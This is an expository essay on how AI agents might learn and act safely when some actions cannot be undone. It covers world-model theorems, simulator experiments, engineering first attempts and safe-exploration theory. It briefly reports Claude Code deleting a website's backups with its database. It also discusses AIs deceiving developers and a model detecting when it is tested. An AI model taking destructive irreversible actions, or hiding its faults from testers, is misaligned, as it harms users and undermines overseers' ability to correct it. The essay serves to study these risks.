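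The agent's choices therefore contain a model of its environment, regardless of how its developers trained it. The more reliable the agent is, and the longer the goals it can achieve, the more accurate that model must be. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need such a model. They add that the theorem proves the model exists, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

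The original theorem covers only agents that never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that sometimes do, and to environments the agent can only partly see.

Neither version applies to irreversible actions, because of the third assumption, which Cifuentes keeps: the agent can get from every state to every other. If so, it can always return to where it was, and no action is irreversible. The proof needs this assumption because the agent has to come back to the button a hundred times, whereas it can delete the only copy of a database only once.

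The theorem also gives only a weak guarantee for rare events. For an agent with δ = 10% and n = 101, the estimate for an event with a 50% chance of happening can be off by at most 7.5 percentage points. If the chance is 0.1%, the bound is about 0.47 points, nearly five times the chance itself. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. To guarantee an error smaller than the event's probability, n would have to exceed about 2,200.

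Richens and colleagues point out that agents don't need to learn such unlikely outcomes. An agent can ignore something that spoils one run in a thousand and still have a high success rate. But the success rate counts a wiped database as one failure, the same as a missed deadline. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a capable agent to foresee a rare disaster.

Work by Richens and colleagues suggests that if nobody can feasibly learn how an environment works, no agent can be guaranteed to succeed at a wide range of long tasks there. They conclude that agents will then have to learn some things by acting, at whatever speed the real environment allows.

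### Do agents use a simulator when they have one?

An accurate simulator helps only if the agent consults it at the right moments and acts on what it finds. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues tested this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), using nine models that can read images. The models played two puzzle games, navigated simulated rooms and controlled a simulated robot arm. At every step they could take an action or try one in the simulator first. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right.

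The table shows averages over the four kinds of task for six of the models. The second column gives the share of attempts in which the model used the simulator at least once.

| Model | Used the simulator | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
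| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Six of the nine models did worse with access to a perfect simulator, one stayed the same, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini improved by a point or two. GPT-5 never used the video generator that served as the simulator for questions about pictures. When the researchers required models to simulate before acting, average success fell on all four kinds of task.

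Qian and colleagues examined the failures, using GPT-4o to help sort them. Some models kept simulating and replanning without making progress. Many used the simulator to confirm a single guess instead of comparing alternatives. Attempts with more simulator calls were less successful, although this may partly be because models use the simulator more on harder puzzles.

The experiment's rules may explain some of the losses. In the published procedure, a simulated action uses one of the agent's limited steps, just as a real action does, so a model that simulates a lot has fewer steps left for real ones.

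GPT-5's results in two games were more encouraging than the averages. It improved from 77% to 89% at crossing a frozen lake without falling in, and from 6% to 14% at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Foresight should matter most in games like these, where mistakes can be permanent. But the reported rates are consistent with 64 attempts at each game, so GPT-5 gained only about eight successes on the lake and five at Sokoban. That is too few to be sure that it really improved, and GPT-5 mini improved only slightly on the lake and got worse at Sokoban.

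The WebShop experiment supports the same conclusion. Its agents simulated only before the one action they couldn't undo, and all of them improved, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Requiring a simulation before every action made agents worse. Developers could therefore have the harness run the simulator before irreversible actions instead of leaving that choice to the model, but the harness would first have to recognise those actions.

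The strongest models in these tests date from 2025, so the figures may understate what current models can do. The June 2026 survey by Li and colleagues still lists agents' poor use of world models as an open problem. It also describes attempts to train agents to simulate actions before taking them. In one, Dyna-Mind, a model learns to write predictions into its reasoning and compare them before deciding. Better predictions correlated with greater task success. But part of the training involves carrying out the imagined plans in the real environment and showing the model the results, so it still learns partly from real mistakes.

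## How far can calculation and ground tests replace a real first trial?

Learned world models predict from records of past events, so they are weakest on actions that nobody has recorded. An agent could instead calculate the result from the laws of physics, or rehearse the action under safe conditions, as engineers do before a launch. A sufficiently accurate calculation or realistic rehearsal can replace a real first trial.

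### The case against thought alone

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *Thinkism* (2008), on his blog The Technium, that intelligence alone can't solve most scientific problems. He calls the belief that it can "thinkism". He was answering a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI takes hours to work out how proteins fold, orders some proteins by post and has molecule-sized machines a few days later.

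Kelly objects that much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Nobody could work out how cells age just by reading the scientific literature, because the experiments that would separate the right theory from the wrong ones haven't been done. Those experiments take time, and thinking faster doesn't make cells divide sooner. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but someone has to check the simulation against real cells, which develop at their normal speed. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science, but denies that the discoveries will come at once.

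Protein folding has since provided evidence for both sides. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins accurately without a new experiment for each one. But it had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over five decades. Other people's past experiments can replace an agent's own trials if the new case is similar enough to the old ones. How much Kelly's objection limits AI therefore depends on how many questions existing data can settle, which nobody knows.

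A computational physicist has turned the objection into a test for plans. A plan passes if someone could carry out each step within the first few tries, with almost no experiment. If any step fails the test, the planner has to experiment, which takes time and allows mistakes. The physicist's main example is the band gap, a much-studied property of materials.

### Calculating a band gap

Electrons in a solid can only have energies within certain ranges, called bands. The band gap is the forbidden range between the highest filled band and the next one up. It determines which light a solar cell absorbs and what colour an LED gives off. An LED with a gap of 2.3 electronvolts (eV) shines green and one with a gap of 2.0 eV shines orange-red, so an error of 0.3 eV could leave a designer with the wrong colour.

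In principle, the band gap follows from a single equation, the Schrödinger equation. In practice nobody can solve it exactly for a solid, because every electron repels every other and the computer has to treat them all together. If it divides space into K points along each of three dimensions, describing N electrons takes about

K^(3N)

numbers. The smallest repeating unit of table salt has 28 electrons. With only ten points per dimension, that makes 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and this is only what it takes to write the state down.

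Physicists therefore use approximations. One of the cheapest, LDA, treats the electrons around each point as if they were part of a uniform gas. It underestimates band gaps by about half. GW, named after two quantities in its equations, describes much better how electrons affect one another. In their usual forms, the computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons for LDA and with the fourth power for GW. The physicist illustrated the difference with a 128-core computer that needs one minute for an LDA calculation on 100 electrons:

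| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 h 40 min |
| 1,000 | 16 h 40 min | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

These times are estimates, not measurements, and they assume that the two methods differ only in how they scale, which is a simplification. GW takes longer but still doesn't give a reliable answer. In published results the physicist cited, an elaborate version of GW was off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. The physicist concluded that no practical method could guarantee an error below 1% for an arbitrary material.

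### Does the example still hold in 2026?

The times in the table are out of date. *StochasticGW-GPU* (Thomas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports energies for silicon clusters with up to 35,144 electrons, calculated in minutes on about 1,000 graphics processors. Extending the table to the largest cluster gives nearly three million years. The larger computer explains only part of the difference. The method also replaces sums over every electron state with averages over random samples, so the computation it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of electrons. The sampling leaves a random error of up to 0.03 eV in each energy, which is more than the 1% target allows for ordinary silicon (about 0.01 eV, for a gap of about 1.1 eV).

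Accuracy has improved much less. Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*, compared several methods with laboratory measurements. For 94 materials they had results from every method:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| HSE06, a popular relative of LDA | 0.82 eV |
| mBJ, another relative of LDA | 0.58 eV |
| GW in one pass, with a common shortcut | 0.46 eV |
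| GW in one pass, without the shortcut | 0.31 eV |
| GW repeated until the answer settles | 0.60 eV |
| The same, with a correction for how electrons screen each other | 0.30 eV |

Repeating the GW calculation until the results stopped changing made them less accurate, because errors in the single pass had happened to cancel. The best method gave diamond a band gap of 5.64 eV, close to the measured 5.5 eV, but this was partly luck. The method ignores the vibration of the atoms, which lowers the gap by about 0.4 eV, and another error of nearly the same size offset this one. An agent that tested the method on diamond would trust it too much for materials where the two errors don't cancel.

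Some of the remaining disagreement between calculation and experiment comes from the measurements. For beryllium selenide, the best method gave a band gap of 3.98 eV, while the reference measurement was 5.5 eV. Großmann and colleagues argue that the reference experiment measured a different gap in the same material. A later experiment measured the gap they had calculated and found 3.8 eV. A good calculation can therefore sometimes reveal a bad measurement, though in this case it took another measurement to confirm the problem.

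Machine learning has mainly made the calculations faster. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning the GW Self-Energy Operator for Real Materials*, trained a model that predicted band gaps with an average error of 0.059 eV on 174 test materials. That error is measured against GW results, which may themselves be several tenths of an electronvolt from the true values. *Deep Learning GW Quasiparticle Hamiltonians for Many-Body Excited-State Electronic Structure at Scale* (2026) presents a model that predicts a GW-quality description of the electrons directly from the positions of the atoms. It is fast enough to calculate how vibrations change the gap, the effect missing from the diamond calculation, which would otherwise take many slow GW runs.

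A model can also learn from measurements, as AlphaFold did, though for band gaps it has far less data. *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps* (2026) describes a model that learns how far quick calculations usually are from the measured values and corrects them. It comes close to GW's accuracy with a fraction of the computation. *Benchmarking bandgap prediction in semiconductors under experimental and realistic evaluation settings* (2026) notes that collections of measured band gaps remain small and often identify a material only by its formula, and questions how well models developed on calculated gaps will predict measured ones.

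The example therefore still holds for accuracy but not for time. It was always stronger on accuracy, because more computing time can't remove an error built into the approximation, whereas faster computers and better algorithms can shorten a calculation. A better approximation might remove the error, and the physics doesn't rule out one that is accurate to 1%.

All these calculations describe a perfect crystal. A real lump of silicon contains impurities and defects, and its gap depends on its temperature and pressure. Someone who doesn't know what is in the lump has to measure something to find its exact gap, even if they can solve the equation perfectly.

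### Screening candidates by simulation

A calculation that is too inaccurate to replace an experiment can still make thousands of other experiments unnecessary. The physicist who set the 1% test gives this as a main reason for doing such calculations. Researchers looking for a new material first run a rough simulation to rule out most of the candidates, then run a slower, more accurate one on the rest, and make only the last few in the laboratory.

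Suppose that 10 of 10,000 candidate materials would work. Two simulations each pass 90% of the good candidates and 5% of the bad ones, and their errors are independent.

| Stage | Good candidates left | Bad candidates left | Chance that a random pick works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| After the rough simulation | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |
| After the better simulation | about 8 | about 25 | about 24% |

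The laboratory now has to make 33 materials instead of 10,000. A chemist who can make all 33 has practically solved the problem. An agent that could make only one would still fail three times out of four, although its chance of success has risen more than two-hundredfold. The second simulation would help much less if it shared the first one's errors.

Calculation helps generate-and-test more than it helps a single attempt, because it reduces a long series of trials to a short one. Reducing a short series to a single trial is harder, unless the design has room for error. For example, if a design works with any energy gap between 1.5 and 2.5 eV, a predicted gap of 2.0 eV is probably good enough even if the prediction is off by 0.3 eV.

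### Systems that nobody can predict

Some predictions fail even when the equations are simple and the computer is fast, because small uncertainties grow exponentially in a chaotic system. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the example of detailed weather forecasts, which after about ten days become less accurate than a guess based on the usual weather for the time of year.

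Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through a simpler case. A ball bounces without friction between three round bumpers of radius R, a distance L apart. Two balls that start a tiny distance apart hit the curved bumper at slightly different angles and leave it in slightly different directions, so each bounce multiplies the gap between them by at least

2L / R

With bumpers of radius 2 cm placed 5 cm apart, each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by 5. An initial uncertainty the size of an atom, 10^−10 metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, which is too large to predict whether the ball will hit the next bumper. Quantum mechanics rules out aiming the ball much more precisely than the width of an atom, so no intelligence could predict further.

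Better instruments help little. If a player can place the ball to within a thousandth of a millimetre, the prediction stays accurate for about 6 bounces. Placing it ten thousand times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, extends that only to about 12.

The usual reply is that a planner doesn't have to predict everything. Heninger himself observes that professional pinball players catch the ball on the flippers and send it up ramps where its path is predictable. In an online discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one commenter argued that a capable AI would likewise make plans that don't depend on unpredictable things. For example, an agent that can't forecast rain for an event six weeks away can hire a hall.

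*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that if chaos ruled out planning by an AI, it would also rule out planning by humans, who do plan. To show that an AI couldn't plan much better than humans, someone would have to show that humans have already found nearly all the regularity there is. The essay also points out that people can sometimes control what they can't predict. For example, a double pendulum normally swings chaotically, but shaking it fast enough holds it upright.

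But control of this kind usually requires the controller to keep watching and correcting, and after an irreversible action, correction may be impossible. Another commenter in the same discussion noted that a chaotic system stops doing what its controller wants once the controller loses contact. Chaos is therefore an obstacle for plans that depend on one precise, distant result, such as how a particular person will react to a message next month, but it is little evidence of how many good plans avoid such dependence.

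### Two lost Mars probes

Spacecraft engineers know the physics and test for years, but they can't bring the hardware back after launch. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, uses two of their failures as examples in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (4 May 2026).

NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to weaken. In November 1982, engineers sent it new software to manage the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact. Claude Code similarly destroyed the means of fixing its own mistake when it deleted a website's backups along with its database.

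Mars Observer, an $813 million orbiter, went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine was readied for use. NASA could test the probe in a vacuum chamber on Earth but couldn't reproduce eleven months of weightlessness there.

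A little arithmetic shows why such tests can mislead. Let q be the share of real situations that the tests don't cover, a the failure rate in the situations they do cover, and b the failure rate in the rest. The real failure rate is

(1 − q)·a + q·b

Tests measure how often a system fails in the situations they cover, but not in the situations they miss. If they miss 5% of real situations, a system could pass a thousand tests and still fail up to 5% of the time in use. For a valve that leaks only after months in space, tests miss nearly all real situations. Engineers can estimate the failure rate in the missed situations from theory, but they can't measure it in advance.

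Yudkowsky argues that dangerous systems are particularly hard to test, because making a test safe also makes it different from the real event. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, since a thief who hopes to get the billion has good reason to return the ten dollars.

But his examples are all failures, and he gives no success rates. Viking 1 could just as well be an example of success, since it was NASA's first attempt to land on Mars and it operated for about six years beyond its planned 90-day mission. The Mars Observer probe was lost for good, but NASA could try again, and it later flew copies of several of the probe's instruments on another orbiter.

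### How often do first attempts succeed?

The James Webb Space Telescope, launched in December 2021, is a good counterexample. It was too large to fit in its rocket unfolded, so it had to unfold itself on the way to a point 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, beyond the reach of any repair crew. NASA counted 344 single points of failure, parts whose failure alone could have ended or crippled the mission, and all of them worked. If each part had a 99.9% chance of working, the chance of all of them working would have been only 71%. For a 99% chance overall, each part could fail at most about once in 34,000 attempts.

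One success doesn't prove that the odds were that good, since a mission with even odds would also succeed half the time. But the preparation had removed some fatal faults. In a 2018 ground test, for example, screws and washers came loose from the sunshield's cover. Controllers also commanded most of the unfolding from Earth step by step, and paused it when some motors ran warmer than they wanted. All this was expensive. The telescope cost about $10 billion and launched more than a decade late.

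New rockets do worse, and a common rule of thumb is that about half of them fail on their first attempt to reach orbit, although the figure depends on which rockets one counts. Experience appears to help. Atlas V, Delta IV and Vulcan, built by companies with decades of practice, all succeeded on their first flights, while the first rockets of SpaceX, Rocket Lab, Virgin Orbit, Firefly and Relativity all failed on their first orbital attempts. But Japan's H3, which also had an experienced builder, failed on its first flight in 2023.

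A small mistake can make a launch fail. According to Rocket Lab, misconfigured ground equipment lost its rocket's data signal, and safety officers destroyed the rocket even though it was flying normally.

Computer chips have the lowest success rate of the three, although designers simulate them extensively and understand their physics very well. In the Wilson Research Group's 2024 industry survey, the first fabricated version was good enough for production in only 14% of projects, down from 24% two years earlier. One reason is that chips have too many possible inputs to test them all. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 10^22 years. Designers can prove some circuits correct without trying every input, but they can't yet do that for a whole modern chip and everything it interacts with.

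The 14% figure, like other success rates from fields that allow retries, probably understates what the same engineers could do if they had only one chance. A chip that misses the standard usually still works well enough for engineers to find its faults, and a second version takes months and a lot of money but doesn't bankrupt the company. Because they can try again, they have less reason to keep checking before the first attempt. Webb's builders had only one chance, so they spent heavily on checking before launch.

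### What successful first attempts have in common

The successes mostly relied on known physics. Yudkowsky himself argues that good engineers in unforgiving fields succeed largely because they choose projects that should work according to established science, and then put enormous effort into preventing surprises. A spacecraft engineer asked to build a contagious virus that stops ageing would refuse, because nobody has a theory of what such a virus would look like, and careful checking can't make up for the lack of one.

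They also used parts that had already worked elsewhere, so some of the first attempt was a repetition. This helps only if the conditions are the same. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket reused navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4. On its first flight, in 1996, Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 had. A number grew too large for the software to store, the navigation system shut down, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after liftoff.

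Ariane 5 had a backup navigation unit, but it ran the same software and had failed in the same way a moment earlier. A backup protects only against failures that don't disable both units at once. If each unit fails on 1% of flights and the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in 10,000. If one in ten of each unit's failures has a cause that disables the other unit too, both fail on about one flight in 900.

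Safety margins may be the most useful protection when calculation is inexact. An engineer who can predict the load on a bridge to within 20% can build it to carry twice that load, and it will hold the first time. This works only when the engineer can afford the extra strength and knows which changes make the design safer. Adding steel makes a bridge safer, but an agent writing to an angry customer has nothing similar to add to the email.

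An AI agent has a good chance of succeeding on its first try at a task like moving a company's files to a new server, because the rules are known, the commands have worked millions of times, and the agent can keep a backup. Its chances are much worse when the result depends on how strangers will react or on biology that nobody has worked out.

### Does earlier experience transfer?

Yudkowsky applies the argument to people building AI, particularly superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He argues that they can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone if the methods fail. The first system strong enough to kill everyone will put the methods in a new situation, and if they fail then, nobody will be left to improve them. He doesn't claim that every mistake along the way is fatal. A shoe company can redesign its shoe many times, though it usually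 can't recover from running out of money.

Critics of this argument say developers can learn a great deal beforehand, because weaker AIs may show the same faults as stronger ones. For instance, they may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would let developers catch the problem and practise fixing it. As a commenter under Yudkowsky's essay noted, both sides can accept that there is a first critical attempt and that earlier experiments teach something. They disagree about how much of what developers learn will still apply to that attempt.

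Yudkowsky expects calculation and ground tests to fall far short of replacing a real first trial of superintelligence. He thinks the step from today's AI to superintelligence is much larger than the step from NASA's test chambers to space, and that AI researchers understand their models far less well than NASA understood space. The engineering record supports part of this, since the first attempts that succeeded mostly had a solid theory behind them. But AI developers can run thousands of cheap experiments on weaker models, an option that builders of Mars probes didn't have.

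Developers could measure part of the disagreement by predicting the faults of each new, stronger model from the previous one, then counting how many they missed. A good record would show that experience carries over from one model to the next. That record would be weaker evidence about the first model that could do irreparable harm, particularly if that model could tell when its developers were testing it.

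## What can be learned by small trials when some mistakes are permanent?

When an agent can't determine what an action will do by calculation or rehearsal, it can still run a low-stakes trial, a small real action that it takes to learn something before a larger commitment. For example, a company that wants to send a new offer to 10,000 customers can send it to 100 first and read the replies. A trial helps only if it is harmless, and an agent in an unfamiliar environment may not know which actions are harmless. Learning theorists have worked out what such an agent can achieve and what it has to know in advance.

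### Two doors without exits

Theorists usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state, and a reward for each step. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent got there. In an online shop, the state might be the current page, the cart and the customer's account, and an action might be a click. The agent has to learn the probabilities and rewards.

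Most of the theory assumes, as Richens and colleagues had to, that some sequence of actions leads from every state to every other. Theorists call this ergodicity. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) explains that an agent in such an environment can eventually recover from any mistake. A learner can therefore try everything. If it wastes 1,000 steps on bad experiments and then acts perfectly for a million, it loses about 0.1% of the possible reward.

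Theorists measure a learner's losses as regret, which is the reward a well-informed agent would have collected minus the reward the learner collected. A learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than time, so that its average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show what happens without ergodicity. An agent faces two identical doors, each leading to a room with no exit. In one room the agent receives a reward of 1 at every later step, while in the other, which is a trap, it receives 0.

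Let p be the probability that the agent opens the left door. If the trap is on the left, the agent falls into it with probability p, and if the trap is on the right, with probability 1 − p. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more, so for every possible learner there is a world in which it loses, on average, at least half of all future reward. More intelligence doesn't help, because the agent can't observe any difference between the doors before it chooses. If the rooms had exits, the agent could look into both and lose only a few steps.

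If the corridor gives a reward of 0.5 per step, an agent that never opens a door is safe but gets only half the reward it would get in the good room. Without further knowledge, a learner can't guarantee both safety and good results here.

Plaut and colleagues sort earlier theories by how they avoid this problem. Many assume that the environment is ergodic or that something periodically resets the agent. Others give the agent prior knowledge or outside help. Some compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. An agent already in the trap performs perfectly by that measure, because nothing it does there changes the outcome.

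### Why an agent that tries everything eventually destroys itself

Judging an agent only by how well it acts from its current situation is very lenient, because it ignores the lasting harm of earlier mistakes. Yet Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent guaranteed to meet this standard in every environment will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated in a dangerous one.

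Let V be the reward the agent can expect from now on, with later rewards counting for less, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let V* be the most that any agent could expect from the same position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1,

V* − V → 0 as time goes on

in every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Such an agent may make terrible mistakes early on, but it must eventually act as well as its position allows, whichever of these environments it is in.

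The theorem also assumes that V never approaches its maximum of 1 in the agent's actual environment (there is no "heaven"). Under the theorem's assumptions, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event becomes inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity to cause it with even a small fixed probability.

If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses every means of doing so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent would have to lose much of its power before it could no longer harm itself. They compare it to a mental hospital, where even a pen can be dangerous.

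The proof shows that the agent must keep trying everything:

1. Suppose the agent pulls a certain lever seven times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical except that the eighth pull brings the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never makes an eighth pull, so its experience is the same in both environments and it behaves the same way in both.
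4. In the second environment, it therefore passes up the maximum reward forever, which an asymptotically optimal agent can't do.
5. So the agent must pull the lever again and again, without end. The same argument applies to any other sequence of actions that a program could specify.

If one of those sequences destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the agent's chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. A second theorem gives a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

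The theorem doesn't say how soon the disaster comes. It also depends on a requirement that a sensible agent need not meet. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can get a reward of 0.5 at every step or press a button that gives a reward of 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50% belief that the button never works and a 25% belief that it works already. Pressing it once at the start has an expected value of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for leaving it alone, so the agent should try. If it presses the button at step 100 and still gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the button never works. Another press then has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying.

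This agent isn't asymptotically optimal, because the button might start working at step 200. But giving up is reasonable, and people do it too. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and accepted that he might be missing out. The theorem is therefore a good argument against pursuing certainty of eventually finding the best behaviour everywhere. It doesn't show that an agent with some prior beliefs can't learn in a dangerous environment.

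### What resets are worth

If the agent can reset, it can open one of the two doors, return to the start if it was the wrong one, and open the other. In the standard theory of reinforcement learning, the agent gets such a reset after every episode. In *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) studied what an agent gains if it can also return during training to any state it has already visited, as a player can load a saved position instead of restarting the game.

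The agent gains mainly from being able to repeat one moment many times. Suppose a customer's reply depends partly on chance. After one reply, the agent can't tell whether it chose a bad message or was unlucky. If it can return to the same moment and send the same message 50 times, it can average the results. The algorithm SimGolf uses such averages to test many candidate estimates of future reward and discards those that don't fit.

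To come within ε of the best possible reward, SimGolf needs a number of samples that, apart from constants and smaller factors, is at most

H^5 · C² · log(M/δ) / ε^4

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, M is the number of candidate estimates, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. C measures how differently the agent's possible strategies spread over the environment. It is small if one fixed mix of situations represents fairly well what the agent would meet under any strategy. The formula doesn't include the number of states, so the agent can learn even if it never sees the same state twice. But doubling the length of an episode multiplies the bound by 32, and halving ε multiplies it by 16. The bound is an upper limit, and the algorithm may need far fewer samples.

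The result requires one of the candidate estimates to be correct, which is a weaker assumption than earlier algorithms for this kind of environment needed. With resets, an agent can also learn in a difficult class of environments where most of what it sees has nothing to do with its actions. For example, a robot's camera might show passing traffic and changing light, while only a few objects respond to the robot. Earlier methods handled only special cases of this problem.

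Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture but don't prove that these same assumptions wouldn't be enough without the extra resets. SimGolf needs too much computation to be practical, and their more practical algorithm, RVFS, needs stronger assumptions. They also cite some practical evidence that resets help. Go-Explore, a program that returned to saved positions in Montezuma's Revenge, beat the best agents without this ability by a wide margin.

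The agent needs these resets only during training, not when it uses the strategy it learned. This is the theoretical counterpart of a coding agent that practises in a sandbox before working on a live system. The guarantee applies only if the live system behaves like the sandbox.

### Going only where there is a way back

An agent that can't be reset can still explore if it stays close to what it knows. Moldovan and Abbeel compare this to a beginner flying a model helicopter, who at first hovers so low that switching off the engine does no damage. They call an exploration plan δ-safe if the agent can get home with probability at least δ whenever someone calls it back.

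Finding the best δ-safe plan is hard. Even deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Their algorithm therefore uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. It rejects some safe plans but accepts no unsafe ones, provided the agent's beliefs about the environment are sound. At every step, the agent does the following:

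1. It updates its beliefs about the environment from what it has just seen.
2. It works out the best way home from each state, with a penalty for moves whose results are uncertain.
3. Among the plans with a high enough chance of return, it picks the one that promises to reveal most.
4. It takes the first step of that plan and starts again.

The agent must have a way back that it can follow. A rover isn't safe if it is certain that one of two paths leads back but can't tell which, and can't recover from taking the wrong one.

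Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover, using height data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes that it couldn't climb back up. The table shows how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain fell over 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

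The rover without a safety rule learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Caution therefore helped even when the only goal was to gather information, although too much of it slowed the rover down. But the 98% chance of staying safe applies to each plan, not to the whole expedition. If 100 successive plans each carried an independent 2% risk, the rover would have only a 13% chance of surviving them all. The real risk is probably lower, since the method tends to overestimate danger.

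SafeMDP, the algorithm that Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, introduced, offers a guarantee for the whole exploration. It assumes that the agent knows where each action leads but not which places are safe. Every state has a safety value that must stay above a threshold h, and similar states have similar values. If d is the distance between two states, their values differ by at most L·d, where L is a known constant. The agent also needs a safe seed, a starting set of states that it knows to be safe and can move between freely. It then repeats these steps:

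1. It estimates the safety values from its measurements so far, and calculates a cautious lower limit for each.
2. It classifies a new state as safe if some known state's lower limit, minus L·d, is still at least h.
3. It removes every state that it can't reach from the known safe area, or from which it can't get back by a safe route.
4. Among the remaining states, it looks for those where a good measurement could prove further states safe.
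5. It goes to the most uncertain of these by the shortest safe path and takes a measurement.
6. It stops when no such measurement could teach it much more.

Suppose a location is safe if its safety value is at least 2, and this value changes by at most 1 per metre. If the agent is confident that the value where it stands is at least 5, it can also be confident that every location within 3 metres is safe to visit, including those it hasn't tried. A measurement at the edge of that area may then extend the area it knows to be safe.

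The user can set in advance the probability that SafeMDP never enters an unsafe state. SafeMDP also maps everything that any agent could safely reach from the same start, to a chosen accuracy and with a finite number of measurements.

On a 120 by 70 metre area of simulated Martian terrain, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable part without an unsafe move. A version that didn't check for a way back got stuck, and a version without the safety limit crossed the edge of a crater. But Turchetta and colleagues used less cautious settings than their theorem requires, and they had to tune the model of the terrain to make exploration safe and useful. On a real rover, those settings would need to be right before the first drive.

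Both methods limit what an agent can learn. SafeMDP never discovers anything valuable that lies beyond a dangerous strip of ground. It also never takes an irreversible action, because it enters only states it can leave. An agent using it in an online shop could explore every page up to the checkout but could not buy anything. For that last step, the agent needs information from a source other than its own attempts.

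### Asking for help

A mentor can tell an agent what it cannot safely learn by trial. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that makes a series of decisions and can ask a mentor what to do at any point. Each wrong decision carries some chance of catastrophe, defined as irreparable harm. The agent should be nearly as safe as the mentor while needing less help over time.

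In general, an agent cannot be sure of avoiding catastrophe if it asks a mentor about a shrinking share of its decisions. In some environments, the mentor is perfectly safe but such an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into more kinds than the agent has questions, and an answer about one kind gives the agent no information about the others.

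For example, suppose an agent faces a million decisions across 30,000 kinds of situation, each with two possible actions, and can ask 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 29,000 kinds and is wrong about half the time. In the construction from the proof, a wrong choice causes a catastrophe about once in 120,000 times. But the agent makes about 480,000 wrong choices, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2%.

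The positive result needs two further assumptions. One is that the mentor follows a rule from a known and fairly simple family. For example, the agent might know that the mentor approves every refund below some fixed limit, but not know what the limit is. After seeing the mentor approve $40 and refuse $200, the agent is unsure only about the amounts in between.

The other assumption is local generalisation. If the mentor chose an action in one situation, taking the same action in another situation at distance d changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L·d, compared with the mentor's own choice there. The algorithm works like this:

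1. The agent predicts what the mentor would do, based on earlier answers.
2. It looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action.
3. If even that one is too different, it asks, and does what the mentor says.
4. Otherwise, it acts on its own prediction.
5. Now and then, it also asks at random to improve its predictions.

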